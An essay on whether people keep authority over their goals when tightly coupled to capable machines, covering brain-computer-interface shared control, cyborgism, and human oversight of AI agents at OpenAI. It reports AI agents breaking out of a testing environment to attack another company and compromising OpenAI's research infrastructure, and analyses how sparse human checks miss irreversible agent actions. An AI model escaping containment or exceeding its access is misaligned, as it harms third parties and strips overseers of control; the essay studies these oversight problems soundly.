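# Whether human goals persist when a person is tightly coupled to a capable computational system

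## What it means for a person's goals to stay in charge

People increasingly act through computational systems that select what they see, complete what they do or advise them from moment to moment, such as ranked news feeds, driver assistance and brain-controlled robotic limbs. In some cases the person and the machine are tightly coupled, meaning that each continuously affects the other's next step, so nobody can explain the behaviour of one without the other. Researchers in robotics, neuroscience, philosophy and AI safety all study tight coupling, and they share the question of whether the person's intentions still determine what happens. A person has authority over goals when their goals determine the outcome, and when they can change those goals and have the change take effect.

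### A robotic arm and two cubes

*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports a clinical study in Pittsburgh of two people with tetraplegia, a paralysis that affects all four limbs. Both had electrodes in the brain as part of a brain-computer interface (BCI), which reads brain activity to control a device. The interface's decoder, an algorithm that estimates the user's intent from this activity, sent a robotic arm new velocity commands 33 or 50 times a second. A camera tracked the objects on the table, and software assigned each object a cone-shaped zone leading to a secure grasp. When the robotic hand entered a zone, the software treated that object as the target and began to mix its own commands with the user's.

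In one task, the researchers placed two cubes 10 cm apart and told the participant, a 28-year-old man, but not the robot, which one to lift. He lifted the correct cube in 46% of 24 trials without assistance and in 92% of another 24 with it. His median time fell from 26.3 seconds to 8.3 with assistance. The baseline was weak because his electrodes lay outside the motor cortex, in areas that mainly serve touch and spatial processing.

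The arm served the man's goal on almost every trial. In the 13 unassisted failures, the cube went out of reach or the minute ran out. The arm lifted the wrong cube only once, when the assistance was on. A single event cannot establish a rate, and the man's own steering may have been at fault. Still, clumsy control rarely leads to this kind of error, where the arm successfully grasps something the person did not want.

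The researchers could score that error only because they had assigned the goal themselves. Outside a laboratory, there is usually no record of the person's goal.

### The loop and its three entry points

The man worked in a loop. He had a goal, looked at the table and the arm, tried to move, and used what he saw the arm do to decide what to try next. A machine can enter this loop at three places: what the person perceives, what gets done, and what the person wants.

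A news feed and the camera on a remote robot both connect to a person through perception. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, distinguish authority over sensing, meaning who chooses where and how to look, from the physical work of carrying it out. They cite an experiment on recognising shapes by touch, in which participants did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. In a tactile maze, however, participants who chose their own route did worse than those who followed a prescribed one.

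The computer in the Pittsburgh arm helps at the action stage, as does a more recent copilot for a BCI worn on the head. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that a paralysed participant used the copilot to finish a robotic-arm task in about six and a half minutes, and that he could not complete the task without it. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands nearly all of the action to the machine. It decodes a goal from brain activity once, before the robot starts, and a learned controller then handles the looking, reaching and gripping. The system was tested with recordings from monkeys and a simulated arm, so no person has yet steered anything this way. The design keeps moment-to-moment decoding noise out of the movement, but an error in the goal carries through the whole task.

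When the machine enters at the third place, its output changes the goal itself, for example through advice or a stream of recommendations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who is gradually radicalised by extreme online content until they quit their job and join an extremist group. That person may perceive and act as capably as before. This kind of influence is hard to notice from inside the loop because people judge results by their current goals, and by those goals nothing has gone wrong.

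### Control as setting and getting goals

The same paper by Chin and colleagues defines control in a way that fits all three entry points. A person is in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and then reliably attain them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Under this definition, nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery, because they cannot win it reliably, or whether the sun rises, because that will happen whatever anyone does.

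The definition from Chin and colleagues concerns whether people can still get what they are after, whereas much writing about AI and control is about whether people can constrain what an AI system does. People may keep control of what they care about while having little direct say over the system that provides it. They may also lose that control through disruption alone, without any AI having gained it.

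They list four requirements:

- The person must be able to set goals and re-set them as circumstances change. A comatose patient has lost this ability altogether. A deadlocked parliament has lost it for one subject and kept it for the rest.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses the situation, decides and intervenes, then senses again. Low sun can break a truck driver's loop at the first step, drink at the second and failed brakes at the third.
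- The means must have enough capacity to meet disturbances. The cybernetician Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and so may a stronger heater that its owner has capped to save fuel.
- The goals of the parts must align with the goal of the whole, in the sense that pursuing one helps to achieve the other. A delivery company that pays drivers per scanned barcode may find that some scan the parcels and keep them.

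In the Pittsburgh study, the assistance mostly helped with the third requirement. The man could choose a cube well enough, but the signal from his brain was too poor for a precise grasp, so the software compensated. This put the fourth requirement at risk, because software that steers towards whichever cube the hand approaches serves the user only while he wants that cube. Chin and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off in which a part with more freedom to act can handle more disturbances but also has more ways to work against the whole, while rules that constrain it reduce what it can handle.

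### Why losing a sub-goal can be harmless

A higher-level goal is what a person ultimately wants, and sub-goals are the intermediate aims they adopt to reach it. Chin and colleagues sort goals into operational, tactical and strategic levels, with ideals above all three, and give the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can give up the planned route to catch the flight. If it is too late for that, they can give up the flight to save the holiday, and if the weather at the destination is dangerous, they can give up the holiday to stay safe. Each time, they abandon a lower goal to keep a higher one. A tourist who insists on the original route keeps the sub-goal but may lose all the higher goals.

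A person can therefore lose control of many details and still control what matters to them. Throughout the Pittsburgh trials, the computer held the robot's wrist steady. A user who wants a cube lifted loses nothing by this, but it would defeat the purpose for a patient who wants to relearn how to turn a wrist. The same division of labour can be harmless for one person and a serious loss for another, depending on where the delegated goal sits in each person's hierarchy of goals.

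Losing control at a lower level can also affect a person's higher-level goals. A driver whose truck skids on a wet road loses control of it for a second or two, which may lead to a small delay or to a fatal crash that ends all the driver's goals.

People revise their goals all the time, so Chin and colleagues need a way to tell healthy revision from harmful drift. They count a change as a failure when the new goal is unattainable or when pursuing it threatens a higher-level goal. This test works for the radicalised worker if he still cares about his safety or his family. But if the influence has reached his ideals, at the top of the hierarchy, there is no higher goal for the change to threaten, and he may set and achieve goals as effectively as ever. He is then in control by their definition, which many people would find hard to accept.

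### Supervisory, traded and shared control

How much say the person keeps during a task depends on how the two parties divide the work.

In supervisory control, the machine acts while a person sets its targets, monitors it and intervenes when needed. A household thermostat is a simple example. Tummala and Hartmann give another, in which a person picks a place to inspect and a drone flies there by itself. In traded control, control passes entirely from one party to the other. Cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes, which returns control of the speed to the driver. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) note in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* that in earlier user studies this kind of switching frustrated people and weakened their sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an action. In shared control, also called shared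 autonomy, the person and machine shape the same action at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system nudges the steering wheel while the driver holds it.

Shared control needs arbitration, a rule that decides how much each party's command counts. A common rule, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe in their review of the field, is a weighted sum. The version in the Pittsburgh study was

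*C* = (1 − *α*)*R* + *αB*,

where *C* is the velocity command that reaches the arm, *R* is the robot's command, *B* is the user's command from the BCI, and *α* is the user's weight. Outside the cone-shaped zones *α* was 1, so the user had full command of where the arm went. Inside a zone it fell along an S-shaped curve as the hand approached the object. With the settings that Downey and colleagues report, the two parties count equally when the hand is about three-fifths of the full distance from the grasping position. At three-tenths the user's weight is down to about 3%, and at the grasping position it is 0.1%.

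The slope arises because the software infers the target with more confidence as the hand gets closer to it. Farhadi and colleagues report that systems in this field usually give more assistance when confidence in the inferred goal is higher. Oddly, this means that as a system gets better at inferring what people want, their commands have less influence while it acts.

### Outcome, power to change it, and feeling

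Researchers can ask three separate questions about a person coupled to a capable computational system: whether the outcome matches the person's goal, whether the person could have changed the outcome, and whether the person feels in control. Chin and colleagues cite a 1996 framework in which the psychologist Ellen Skinner makes a related distinction between objective control, subjective control, and experiences of control.

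The 92% success rate doesn't show what would have happened if the man had changed his mind. He could regain full command by steering the hand out of the zone, and the hand closed only when he commanded it to. An earlier system by Katyal and colleagues started an automatic grasp once the hand came near an object, and the user could not abort it. When the user did want that object, both systems could produce the same result, so success rates on those trials would not show this difference in control.

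Even in the Pittsburgh design, the user had more power to change course at some points than at others. If his weight is 0.1% at the grasping position, he could hardly have steered away from there, and could only leave the hand open. Li and colleagues provide a starker case. In scenes with three cubes, where nothing visible indicated the target, they swapped in brain activity that had accompanied a different goal. The robot's behaviour changed to match, which is strong evidence that the goal in the signal decided the outcome. The best version of the system completed 81% of its grasps. But the system reads the goal once and holds it fixed until the attempt ends, so the user can choose a goal but can't change it partway through.

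The man in the cube task rated the assisted trials at 1.4 on a ten-point scale of difficulty, against 5.6 for the unassisted ones. Downey and colleagues add that both participants could tell when the assistance was active and never commented that it interfered with what they meant to do. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they felt in control, because ease is not the same as a sense of agency and there were only two participants. Reports of how assistance feels also cannot replace the other measurements. Someone whose machine infers correctly every time will get what they want and may well feel in command, but they could have lost the power to change anything without ever having a reason to find out.

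### Four views

There are four main views of what happens to a person's authority as the machine becomes more capable. The most optimistic is that people will keep setting the goals, and machines will only take over more of the work of reaching them. A second is that human authority becomes a formality, because people keep the right to approve or overrule but can no longer follow the machine's work well enough to use it. A third is that a helpful machine changes what people want, so they may still get what they want, but the machine has shaped those wants. The last is that goals come to belong to the person and the machine together, and that asking whose they are assumes a boundary that tight coupling has removed. Farhadi and colleagues see their field heading towards something like this, a "joint cognitive system" in which human and machine work as one unit on goals that neither could reach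 alone. That prospect fits poorly with their principle that the human should lead the team.

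## The view that people will go on setting the goals

The most hopeful of the four views is that a machine can take over nearly all the work of thinking while a person still decides what the thinking is for. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic statement of this view. Licklider predicted "very close coupling" between people and computers, in which "men will set the goals". He compared this relationship to the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree.

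Licklider contrasted this partnership with two existing arrangements. A person using an ordinary tool supplies all the direction, and the tool only extends an arm or an eye. In the large semi-automatic systems of his day, operators mostly did whatever engineers had failed to automate, so the people were there to help the machine. He wanted a partnership in which each side did what the other did badly.

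### Licklider's division of labour

Computers in 1960 could only work on problems that somebody had fully formulated. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers, by which time the battle is over. Licklider wanted the computer to help while the person was still working out what the question was, which required an exchange as quick as a conversation with a colleague.

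In Licklider's plan, people would supply the goals and the motivation, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results, and handle the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. It would also make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action, so even this early plan gave the machine a small influence on decisions. Licklider admitted that the contributions would often be hard to separate. If the computer suggests a course that the person's intuition already favoured, an observer can't tell which of them decided. The outcome matches the person's goal, but it doesn't show whether the person could have got a different outcome if they had wanted one.

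His evidence that people needed such a partner came from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours converting the data to a common form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also wrote that he was embarrassed by how much his choices of what to attempt had depended on clerical feasibility rather than intellectual capability.

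Licklider acknowledged that one man's record of himself is weak evidence, but I think most researchers would recognise what he described. If drudgery already determines which problems a scientist takes up, a machine that removes it gives the scientist more authority over goals than they had alone. This supports the hopeful view better than the bare forecast that people will stay in charge. But if people choose goals according to what is feasible, anything that changes what is feasible also changes their goals. A scientist whose computer plots graphs in seconds, for example, may drift towards questions that graphs can answer.

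In the summary of his paper, Licklider states without qualification that men will set the goals, but in the body he adds "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His paper therefore supports the view that people will go on setting the goals only for an interim of unknown length.

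He also saw the difference in speed between people and computers mainly as a cost problem, which many users could solve by sharing one machine. But Norbert Wiener warned in the same year that machines might act too fast for people to intervene.

Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* had a similar aim. Engelbart wanted to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it in a way that suits their needs, and solve it. The computer adds to the person's means of meeting needs they already have. This describes a good tool well, but it assumes the point in dispute, that the needs stay the same while the means improve.

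### A third layer for the brain

Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has offered a biological reason to expect a more intelligent partner to serve a less intelligent one. Tim Urban set out the argument in a 2017 essay on the company. The limbic system, an older set of brain structures, produces drives such as hunger and fear. The cortex, which reasons and plans, is far more intelligent, yet much of its activity goes toward satisfying those drives. Few people would want to lose either. A digital layer could sit on top and serve both. On Musk's account, phones and computers already form such a layer, but people connect to it slowly, through fingers and speech. An implant would make the connection faster.

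The analogy shows that intelligence and goals can come from different places, and that a person can experience the result as a single self. But the cortex and the limbic system share a body, so if the body starves, both die. They also evolved together, and animals whose planning worked against their own survival tended to leave fewer descendants. A company trains an AI system separately, on data from many other people and towards targets the company chose, and the system can keep running if its user dies. A fast connection between the user and the system would not make them depend on each other for survival as the cortex and the limbic system do.

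The cortex does not always serve the limbic system. People fast, take vows of celibacy and use contraception, and in each case planning overrides a drive. People who expect the digital layer to serve them as the cortex serves the limbic system should therefore be only partly reassured, since the layer might sometimes override their goals too.

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system is not well described as a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. As worded, this slightly misses the target, since Musk's analogy puts the AI in the position of the cortex. The underlying point survives, though. The brain offers no example of a highly capable optimiser that arrived from outside with goals of its own and then settled down to serve.

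The same essay argues that "merging" with an AI system usually turns out to mean interacting with it faster. Someone at a keyboard can already give a system feedback or inspect its workings, and an implant would speed this up. If it made a person twice as effective as a supervisor, the advantage would vanish once the AI became twice as capable. niplav adds that if the system's goals conflict with the person's, a direct connection to the brain makes the person easier to manipulate, and the person's ability to interfere gives the system a reason to remove them.

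That last argument assumes that the AI system is a maximiser, meaning that it pushes some objective as far as it can, and niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, states this assumption openly. The argument about doubling doesn't depend on it. Bandwidth does matter, though, when a weak signal limits the person. With a clearer signal, the man in the Pittsburgh study could have done more of the steering himself. A better connection can help a machine that already pursues a person's goal to follow it more faithfully, but it doesn't make a machine pursue that goal.

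### Cyborgism and the only one steering

One way to avoid the danger of a partner with its own goals is to choose a partner that has none. *Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023) proposed this to people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The aim was to use language models to speed up alignment research without handing it over to autonomous agents.

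The proposal starts from base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

*Cyborgism* describes an agent as having preferences that affect its thinking at critical points. A single nudge from these preferences has little effect, but many nudges in the same direction add up. A base model has no such coordinating preferences and never makes a prediction less accurate to steer the text, so its output wanders. The post compares it to a ball rolling over uneven ground. Every bounce obeys physics, but the further the ball rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will stop.

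The person supplies the missing direction. An interface called Loom displays the text as a branching tree, in which the user can generate several continuations from any point, move between them, and prune those that go off topic. Any consistent push towards one outcome then comes from the user, who is in control because "the human is the only one steering". The authors contrast this with a genie, which takes an order and works out for itself how to fulfil it.

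I find this the most interesting version of the hopeful view because it gives a mechanism. It depends only on the claim that the machine contributes no consistent direction. The person doesn't have to be more intelligent than the machine or trust its goals.

In an appendix on the practice, janus describes choosing among up to a dozen continuations at a time and finding that selection alone could take a text anywhere. But the system also produced far more than janus seemed to put in, including story premises that janus had neither chosen nor expected. A choice among twelve options carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information, while a hundred-word paragraph takes several hundred bits to specify, so the model supplies the rest. This may be harmless if the user wants an entertaining story, just as it was harmless for the Pittsburgh software to hold the robot's wrist steady. It matters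 more if the user is trying to work out what to think, because the model then contributes ideas that may shape the next choice.

### The dispute over who steers

In the comments on the post, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that nobody knows how to tell whether a person who has become part of a cyborg is still in control of it. He considered this the most basic objection to the idea. A proponent of cyborgism agreed that the question was important, replying that the whole point of the project was to find out how to build systems in which the human remains fully in control, and that answering Krueger's question was critical to doing so. The proponent also asked whether cyborgs were any more worrying than other systems with a human in the loop.

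That reply is candid, but it turns the proposal's central claim into a research aim. *Cyborgism* itself warns of a significant risk that people will build such systems and find that the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody has properly formalised agency.

Another commenter, enthusiastic about the project, argued that the claim about steering captures something important but is false unless qualified. Steering also happens inside the model. Human values in the training text already affect what it produces, and the characters it writes sometimes appear to pursue goals. A further commenter suspected that a failure would look more like a new goal that neither part had held than like a power struggle.

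To settle some of this, researchers could give several Loom users the same opening text and model but different aims, then ask independent readers to match each finished text to an aim. If the readers did well, the users' aims would be deciding the outcome, much as swapping the brain signal changed the robot's target in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The test would not detect any change in what the users wanted along the way. "Cyborgism" concedes that much of its evidence is anecdotal, and most of the detailed testimony comes from one unusually dedicated user.

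### When the machine has preferences

It is unclear how much of the premise still holds now that people mostly work with models that developers have trained further. *Cyborgism* had already excluded many of these models. It argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, gradually makes a model more goal-directed. The user then deals with an opaque process whose preferences and biases filter everything.

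Pruning also gives the user less control if the model leans towards a certain kind of answer, because all twelve continuations may lean that way. The user can choose the best of them but cannot choose a branch that the model never offers, and may not notice that it is missing.

NicholasKees and janus use the example of a missile to explain why developers would give machines goal-directed behaviour anyway. A missile's designer can improve its shape and aiming equipment, but wind and vibration limit its accuracy until the designer installs a computer that corrects the course in flight. This small amount of goal-directed behaviour makes the missile much more useful, and the designer still chooses the target. Each further handover is tempting for the same reason. NicholasKees and janus point out that this applies to their own method, because a record of how skilled people steer a model is the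 data that someone would need to automate the steering.

A weaker version of the premise is plausible for base models. What such a model writes need not always reflect the same preference, although when it continues a text about a determined character, it will tend to keep the character determined. The premise fails for systems trained to complete long assignments. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who describes modern AI as "grown more than designed" and warns against assuming that it follows human principles by default. Kahn also notes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Whatever the cause, the agents were doing more than continuing a text in a direction a person had chosen.

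People could still set the goals when they work with trained agents, but for a different reason than the one given in cyborgism, which was that nothing else in the system is steering. Trained agents also steer, so people would have to direct them through supervisory control. This depends on the person's power to change the machine's course. In cyborgism, the hope was that people would have this power automatically.

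### The view inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the current form of this view. It reports that people at the company still set its research priorities, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI published this on 6 September 2026, along with the announcement that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

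The division of labour is recognisably the one from 1960, but the machine does much more of the work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices. The company sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis and communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

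These figures fit the claim, but they are weak evidence for it. They come from the company itself, which calls its measurements preliminary. The volume of text is also a poor measure of who decides, because one sentence about which project to drop may matter more than a million words of code. The published intervention rate is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate researchers who step in to fix a stuck program from those who step in because the agent is answering the wrong question, and only the latter are exercising authority over the goal.

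The events of July and August are stronger evidence, because people changed course and the change took effect. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it restricted its new Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability, and in the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%.

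So managers could still overrule the existing plan, at least once they knew that something was wrong. But they changed the priority of only one model, and the research as a whole continued at nearly the same scale. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline, and the total in the workloads that OpenAI analysed barely changed. The company concludes that computing power freed by new controls will go to other uses.

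Agents may also influence which priorities people set. OpenAI reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though available computing had grown as well. Agents have made some kinds of research much easier. If researchers still choose partly by feasibility, as Licklider found he did, they may set every priority themselves and still move towards the work that agents do well. The published figures can't show whether this is happening.

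OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes it as working under human supervision, while Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions. The two descriptions are compatible if a research question counts as a sub-goal and people keep the higher-level goal it serves. But choosing questions is much of what scientists mean by directing their own work. If the system chose them, people would be left with authority over much more general decisions, such as which field to advance or whether to continue at all.

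The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports an interview from earlier in 2026 in which Pachocki said "you still want people in charge and setting the goals". Licklider had predicted that people would set the goals for a time, whereas Pachocki was describing what one should want. In the same interview, Pachocki expected data centres to take over work that now needs whole corporations, with only a handful of people involved, and he called the resulting concentration of power in some ways unprecedented. In that future, the view that people will go on setting the goals could be correct about the handful, but everyone else would live with goals that other people had set.

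## The view that human authority becomes a formality

OpenAI's managers could pause a training run because they found out something was wrong and still had time to act. A less hopeful view is that people will rarely have both the knowledge and the time to intervene as machines become more capable, so their right to overrule a machine will become a formality.

### Criticism that arrives too late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, made the classic case for this view in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that even if people can eventually understand anything a machine does, they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to act, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. Wiener therefore rejected the common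 belief that a machine must always stay open to human interference because people built it.

The argument only requires a machine to be faster than its operator at some task, not more intelligent. It applies even when the operator has a working off switch. Wiener drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator can have the power to stop a machine but lack the information needed to know when to stop it.

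In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could see the machine making bottles and could have stopped it on any day of those six months, but learned about the market too late. A slower machine would have reduced the damage, but the owner still would not have known when to stop it.

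Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program at IBM that learned from experience, published a reply that September. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by specified rules (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). This is less convincing for systems that developers train than for programs they write by hand. Even if Samuel was right, his argument doesn't address the worry raised by the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner asked.

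### Ten agents and one reviewer

Suppose one person supervises ten software agents, each agent takes six actions a minute, and the person needs 20 seconds to check an action. Together the agents take 60 actions a minute, and the person can check three of them, or 5%.

If the agents carry on without waiting for approval, and the person checks their actions in order, the backlog grows by 57 actions a minute. After an hour it is 3,420 actions, which would take 19 hours to check. The person's verdicts may all be correct, but most will come long after the actions they judge. If the agents do wait, the person keeps a real veto over every action, but the ten agents together complete only three actions a minute, a twentieth of their normal speed. Checking every action at the agents' normal speed would take 20 people.

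A person who checks a random 5% of an agent's actions can still catch repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake 45 times, the person has about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Auditors rely on the same principle. Random checks fail for a single action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, because the person has a 95% chance of never looking at it. Software could pick out suspicious actions for the person to check, which would make better use of the person's time, but the software would then decide what the person gets to judge.

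### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why an operator may be badly prepared to intervene even when there is time. She wrote about supervisory control in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which was also Licklider's complaint about the large systems of his day. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

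Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring for a long time may perform like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades similarly. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

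The operator also needs a sense of what the process is currently doing. Operators on manual control sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until nobody can bring it under control.

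Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster and more accurately than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it decides well. The operator cannot check the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. She concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

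That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. A passenger who cannot fly a plane can tell that it has landed in the wrong city. An operator may also have information about the goal that the computer lacks, such as that customers now want a different product. The conclusion holds best when the operator cannot recognise a bad decision until it has caused harm.

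Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. If they had to follow the computer's decisions in detail, it could use methods and a speed that people can keep up with, even where this was technically less efficient. All of these remedies cost money or slow the system down. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

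*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from industrial plants to everyday AI assistance. Meaningful human control is a standard under which a system responds to the relevant human reasons and its conduct can be traced to a person who understands it. The paper criticises work on this standard for assuming that people are always able to step back in. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but an emergency may not leave enough time even for that. They also distinguish attention, which can recover within a session, from competence, which takes sustained practice to rebuild. If a system returns control but restores only the person's attention, that person may feel in charge without being able to do the job.

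This model is theoretical, and it faces an old objection. Plato had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful, and people later raised similar alarms about the printing press and the calculator, yet human capability did not collapse. Margondai and colleagues reply that AI systems can take over judgement, whereas writing and the calculator took over memory and arithmetic. They add that companies often design AI systems to maximise use, and that many adapt to their users.

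The loss of judgement matters most here, because someone who hands over both an analysis and its evaluation may have no way to check the machine's work. A person who has only forgotten long division can still notice that a bill looks far too high. How much this applies depends on what people delegate, and many use AI only for narrow tasks.

### Why careful operators may lose out

An operator who understood all this could insist on checking properly, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that such operators would last. Though the paper is about whole societies, part of its argument applies to individual operators. It predicts that firms that keep strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage against firms that cede control to AI systems, and that people who give in to the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually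 displace those who resist it.

In the example of the ten agents, an operator who approves each action individually gets through three a minute, while a colleague who lets everything pass gets through 60. Their employer sees the difference in output the same day, but may never learn which mistakes the careful operator prevented.

In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener described the danger of computers getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness". The argument from competition is bleaker, because it implies that even diligent people lose the work to someone less diligent.

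The pressure to drop human checks is weaker when mistakes cost the firm more. If the operator earns $60 an hour, a 20-second check costs about 33 cents. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the operator always catches it. Checking then saves more than it costs in wages if the average harmful action would cost the firm more than about $333, though the firm must also count the cost of delay. Firms might keep the checks for agents that make large payments and drop them for agents that write advertisements.

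Competition therefore tends to eliminate only the checks that cost a firm more than they save it. In deciding which checks to keep, the firm doesn't count harm to other people or consider whether the operator still has a say.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such arguments include only the feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out resistance, conflict and collective action. He says they therefore treat technology as if it determined what society does. He borrows the image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. For the single operator, this means that a union, a professional body or a regulator could require the same checks of every competitor, so that being careful would no longer be a disadvantage.

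This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion. Neither paper measures which force is stronger.

Outside pressure may also keep a person in a system without preserving that person's authority. Bainbridge expected people to remain in some automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. But an operator who approves every action without reading it, at 60 actions a minute, still satisfies a rule that requires human approval.

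### The reply from delegation

The main reply to this view is that people have always relied on specialists and institutions that act faster or know more than they do, without losing their own goals. A patient cannot check a surgeon's movements. Chin and colleagues give the example of the Apollo programme, which involved up to 400,000 workers at its height. No politician could have followed all their work, but the United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon and achieved it. The directors of a large company probably see much less than 5% of what its employees do.

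This reply refutes the simplest version of the argument from speed. If an operator can judge the agents' finished work, it may not matter that 95% of the steps went unchecked, because those steps served sub-goals the operator was willing to delegate. But delegation works only under certain conditions, which may not hold when the operator is tightly coupled to a machine.

One condition is that the delegate understands what the person wants. A surgeon knows without being told that a patient who asks for an end to the pain also wants to survive the operation. Wiener warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

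The person must also be able to judge the work at their own pace, before too much depends on it. A patient can get a second opinion before an operation, and everyone could see whether the astronauts had landed. In tight coupling, the machine's next step may arrive while the person is still responding to the last one. The person may have no finished work to inspect and no time to inspect it. They may not even know what they have handed over, and Bainbridge stresses that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling, and how.

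Delegation also requires a way to take the work back. A company can dismiss a manager because other people could do the job. If an operator's skills have faded and nobody else in the firm has kept theirs, the operator may only be able to replace one machine with another.

Human delegates also restrain the institutions they work for, without any contract having to require it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions stay at least loosely tied to human needs because people staff them. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, soldiers can refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security forces. If machines replaced these people, that restraint would weaken, even if everyone kept the same formal rights.

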